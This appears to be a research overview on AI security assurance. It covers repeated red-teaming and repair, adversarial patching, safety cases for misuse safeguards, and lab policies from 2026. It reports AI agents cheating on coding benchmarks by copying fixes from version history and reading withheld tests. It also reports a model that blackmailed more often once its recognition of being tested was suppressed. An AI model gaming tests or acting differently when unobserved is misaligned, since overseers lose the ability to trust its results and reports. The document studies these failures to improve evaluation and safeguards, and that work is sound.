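Unlike forecasting, repeated testing and repair can remove failures under the strict conditions that Majumdar and Chavan set out. One condition is that every repair works, but this can be relaxed if developers keep trying. If each repair works only half the time, the expected wait at most doubles, as long as failed repairs do not undo earlier ones.

Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks speed the process up most. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round of testing finds one of them at random, possibly one that developers have already fixed. If each repair stops only the attack found, fixing everything takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten families of 100 and each repair stops an entire family, it takes about 29 rounds. A developer who trains a model on thousands of near-copies of one attack is closer to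 the first case if the model learns only their wording.

Majumdar and Chavan add that if a model's answers vary, the developer must state an acceptable failure probability and give evidence for it. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 300 replays of a known attack, all unsuccessful, to claim that it now works less than 1% of the time.

The second part of their paper asks when an attacker would stop trying. In this model, attacker and defender race to find a flaw. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits until the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up when

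m · μ ≥ v · r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws before an attack, and μ is the rate of repair after a break-in. On the right-hand side, v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is the rate at which a unit of effort finds a flaw, and c is the cost of that effort. In the paper's baseline example, m and μ are both 1, the right-hand side is 4, and the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both m and μ would deter the attack. If attacks then cost half as much, the right-hand side would rise to 8 and the attack would be worthwhile again.

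Faster repair can be worth investing in even when it doesn't make break-ins rarer. In one comparison, the attacker succeeded 58% of the time whether or not the defender could invest in faster repair, but the investment cut the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25 units. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration. To apply the condition to a real product, a developer would need to know what attackers gain and spend, and to update both figures as automated attack tools improve.

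## Rules for accepting a repair and closing a case

Software companies had to decide when a repair was good enough long before AI developers did, and attackers have often proved them wrong. Google's Project Zero studies *zero-days*, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has fixed them. The team compared zero-days caught in real attacks with flaws that were already public. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 6 of the 24 caught in 2020 were closely related to known flaws. The count was at least 9 of 18 for the first half of 2022 (Stone, 2022) and 17 of 41 for the full year (Stone, 2023, *The ups and downs of 0-days*).

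In many of these cases, the company had blocked only the path that the sample exploit took. Stone considers a patch complete if it is both *correct*, so that nobody can exploit the flaw, and *comprehensive*, so that it covers every variant. Microsoft's repairs to an old part of Internet Explorer met neither standard. One patch in 2019 did not stop the original exploit. A second patch that November stopped it and a variant, but by January 2020 attackers were using another variant that differed by a few lines of code.

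Later changes can also undo a good repair. In 2013, programmers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind the Safari browser. A change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

These figures are shares of exploited flaws, not of patches, so they do not measure how often patches fail, and most patches may well hold. But they show that attackers look for what a patch left open. Stone recommends that companies do the same before release by finding the root cause, searching for similar flaws elsewhere, and showing the planned fix to whoever reported the problem.

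### Attacking the patch

AI agents now write security patches, and researchers have had to work out how to judge them. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives into a folder. A malicious archive could contain a file name that placed the file outside that folder. The 2016 fix stopped the reported attack by rejecting any file whose full path did not begin with the folder's path. But if the folder was /tmp/x/target, the check still accepted a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL, because that path begins with the same characters. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later.

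The P2Patch system tries to find such gaps before anyone accepts the patch:

1. An attacking agent writes an exploit that works on the original program.
2. A repairing agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the repairing agent has to stop that exploit too. This can go on for four rounds.
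5. The system replays all the exploits and runs the program's ordinary tests, and two people review the patch.

Each replay has three possible results: the exploit works, the program blocks it, or the run is inconclusive. A run that crashes because of a faulty test setup is inconclusive, so it does not count as a successful repair.

In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had stopped the first exploit. The chance of finding another bypass did not fall in later rounds (41%, 37%, 53% and 50%), although only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 reached the fourth. The system did not check whether each bypass was different from earlier ones, so 41% may be somewhat too high.

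Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. On average, the patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix stops, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass. Searching for bypasses helped, but it raised the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09. About 15% of the attacks still succeeded, and only about three percentage points of that came from flaws for which the system produced no acceptable patch.

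A patch also has to leave the program working. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repair 112 historical bugs. Its patches stopped the known exploit in 90.2% of cases, but only 60.7% passed the tests that the original developers had written for their fix. One bug crashed the programming language PHP when a function received a number and a list. A patch that rejects all inputs of different types stops the crash, but it also rejects a number paired with a piece of text, which PHP is meant to accept. PHP's existing tests did not catch this error.

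A patch can fail a developer's test because the flaw is still open or because the patch blocks too much, as Claude Fable 5's biology classifier did at launch. In either case, replaying the exploit makes the patch look better than it is. *CONTRAFIX* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar gap. Its repair system passed a benchmark's checks in 92.0% of cases, but an audit found that only 58.2% of the passing patches were correct.

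### Route closure and channel closure

In the work by Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, the flaw is in a benchmark and the attacker is the AI agent taking the test. One of their three repairs shows why a replay is not enough. A replay tests only for route closure, so fresh attempts are also needed to test for empirical channel closure.

The task came from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in real software projects. The project's version history contained the official fix, and one run's log recorded an agent opening it. The judges disagreed about whether this was cheating, but the researchers sealed the history as a precaution. When they replayed the agent's command, it failed. But a readable copy of a test that the benchmark was supposed to withhold remained elsewhere on the system. An agent found and read it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers deleted the copy and ran another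 round with two models. No agent reached the protected material, and one solved the task legitimately.

A handful of clean attempts is weak evidence by itself. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding another copy, eight attempts would still find nothing 29% of the time. The better reason to trust this repair is that the researchers knew what had leaked and removed it. A developer who retrains a model can rarely identify and remove the cause of a failure in this way.

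Another of the repairs shows why it is important to check that honest work can still succeed. Three models had used different websites to download a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. Blocking the websites one by one would have left others open, so the researchers cut off all network access. Each model then got three new attempts, and only Fable 5 succeeded, once. That success was the researchers' only evidence that an agent could still solve the task.

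By this standard, Anthropic's 99% figure for its new Fable 5 classifier is evidence of route closure only.

### Did the newest models stop cheating?

Luo and colleagues measured a fall in cheating at Anthropic, and OpenAI had a similar fall. The table shows the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one confirmed violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
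| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The comparisons do not establish that OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. Luo and colleagues call them descriptive and do not attribute the differences to better alignment, for two main reasons. The runs did not all have the same settings, so some models may have been able to reach the version history or the internet when others could not. The models also passed different tasks, partly because a model that can solve a task only by cheating will fail it once it stops cheating, and the task then drops out of the calculation.

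As with Anthropic's models, the difference in tasks passed explains little of the fall in violations for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but had 71 fewer tasks with violations. A difference in settings is a bigger concern, because most of the decline came from one kind of cheating, copying answers from the version history. Across all five benchmarks in the study, such cases fell from 84 to 1 for the two OpenAI models and from 33 to 7 for the two Anthropic models. This could mean that the new models had learned not to look at the history, or that they couldn't access it in their runs. Running the old and new models again with identical access would settle the question.

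On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rate was slightly higher for Fable 5.1 (3.0%) than for Fable 5 (1.5%). Those rates represent only a few tasks, but they show no sign of a general repair at Anthropic. OpenAI's rate on the same benchmark fell from 12.8% to zero.

### How a safety case works

A replayed exploit, a bypass search and a clean test each support a narrow claim. A *safety case* combines such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965 and that makers of cars and medical systems have since adopted it.

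The writer starts with a main *claim* and divides it into smaller ones. *Evidence* supports the smallest claims, and an *argument* explains why that evidence is enough. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. For example, "our red team found no universal jailbreak" supports the claim that criminals will not find one, and "the red team had only a week" is a defeater. The writer has to answer the defeater or admit that the doubt remains.

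*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a full safety case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a *novice*, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant with safeguards does not raise expected harm above a threshold T.

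The red team provides the central measurement. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get as many answered as possible while the developer records the time spent. A red-teamer who would have been banned keeps working, but the developer adds to their recorded time the time a separate team needed to get around a ban. The result is a curve E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

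The next step turns time into risk. Let p(t) be the probability that a novice who works for time t succeeds. If a novice makes Q requests per day, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the safeguards delay a novice's progress by the time it takes to evade them. The expected harm per year is

a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist and compares the remainder with T.

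To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 novices try each year. With an unguarded assistant, those who work for 30 days and make 300 requests have a 5% chance of success, and those who give up sooner have none. If 40% last 30 days, the expected number of successes per year is 20 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.4. The red team finds that evading the safeguards for 300 requests adds 60 days, so a novice now needs 90. If only 10% last that long, the expected number falls to 0.1. If novices without any AI assistant would succeed 0.02 times a year, the guarded assistant adds 0.08 expected successes per year.

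Unlike a count of red-team hours alone, this calculation accounts for how long attackers are willing to keep trying. A defense that takes sixty days to evade is strong against people who give up after a month but weak against people who would spend a year.

### What would defeat the argument

Clymer and colleagues list the claims that their conclusion depends on, so a reader can see where it might fail:

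- The requests may not represent what a novice would ask.
- The red team may be less skilled or less motivated than real attackers. The imaginary developer therefore hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, and excludes anyone with shares in the company.
- The developer may have trained the safeguards on the red team's attacks, so that they stop this team better than they would stop others.
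- The assistant may behave differently in the test than in use.
- Novices may cause harm by a route that the developer did not consider.

A universal jailbreak that appears after release would also remove most of the delay. The developer therefore keeps the red team working, lets it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk approaches T. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of all safeguards with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to make progress. They admit that the one-month limit is arbitrary and that the approach does not suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

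Several parts of the case rest on "expert assessment" alone, including nearly all the numbers in the risk model and the claim that the requests are representative. The claim that the assistant behaves the same in tests and in use rests on two reasons. The first is that language models seem unable to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. This is harder to accept after later experiments in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often once researchers had suppressed its recognition of the test. The second reason, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, still seems sound.

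### Cases written to reach a conclusion

People who write safety cases usually want the system released. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. They also report an objection from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

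Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI start too late. Developers finish a model, test it and base their case on finding nothing unacceptable. In aviation, the argument for an engine's safety includes engineers' design decisions as well as test results. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training begins, record how each decision reduced them, and keep the case up to date until they withdraw the system. The misuse example partly meets this demand because testing continues after release, but it begins with a finished assistant.

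Outside review is another remedy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review, in which six reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

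The reviewers disputed the first step, the assumption that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, and found no worked examples or formal threat modeling for it in Google DeepMind's paper. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident required stealth, only access to a sensitive system whose ordinary controls failed. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model would get the same chance, but they do refute the assumption about ordinary oversight.

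The reviewers also found that the case did not define "severe harm" or specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model. They could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini. Still, they praised Google DeepMind's unusual openness about its reasoning, without which they could not have found these problems.

They recommend that reviewers build *counter-cases*, which argue for the opposite conclusion, and ask how long a safety case remains valid. Its duration matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case says a model lacks. The reviewers want the case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

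A writer can appear thorough by listing many weak objections and dismissing them all, and can even manipulate numerical measures of confidence. To address this, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes keeping a written record of every objection, or "defeater", including the dismissed ones, with the reasons for each decision and the assumptions behind it. A later reviewer can then see which dismissals no longer hold.

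### What governments and companies required in 2026

Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, built their example on the institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards. The principles have five steps. In the example, the developer first describes the attacker and the harm, then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover testing, and in the fifth the developer assembles the full argument. The order matters because defining the attacker before testing makes it hard for the developer to choose a weaker one afterward.

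California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on companies' voluntary policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models above computing thresholds set by law. OpenAI still manages the most serious risks under a separate, older policy that does not depend on those thresholds.

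That older policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For "Critical" capability, the requirement also applies during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The wording leaves much to their judgment.

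Early versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set required safeguards for each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that such harm will not become significantly more likely, including a strong case that users cannot reliably keep getting around the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers continually adapt.

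Anthropic's promise about its own safeguards is easier to check. It says its classifiers will remain at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An outside tester could have the same attackers try to break both the old and new systems, then compare the results. But the standard is relative, and a safeguard that was adequate for a model in 2025 may be too weak for a more capable one.

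**Adaptive testing.** The misuse example describes adaptive testing most specifically, with a red team that may try any input, can work for months and is paid more if it succeeds. Anthropic lists red-teaming, bounties and intelligence about real attackers as continuing work. For models that could automate AI research, it also plans an internal red team that finds jailbreaks better than all its bounty participants combined. This goal is useful because Anthropic can measure it, and because specialists had found more in Fable 5 than bounty hunters did.

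**Independent review.** Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This addresses the obvious risk that a company will choose a friendly reviewer. OpenAI consults outside experts, but its own leaders decide on safeguards.

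**Retesting.** In the misuse example, the developer updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to block newly reported jailbreaks. The version the red team tested is therefore replaced within a day, so testing has to be continuous. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its regular capability tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Its current policy also provides for updates on individual models between Risk Reports, a procedure the company refined in May 2026.

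Greater capability can be a reason to reopen a case even when nothing has gone wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

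To decide how much a new attack should matter, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer add it to the risk model and act if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. Under this rule, Anthropic would have made a new estimate as soon as it received Amazon's report on Fable 5. It would have taken the model offline only if the estimate came too close to a limit it had set before anyone knew about the attack.
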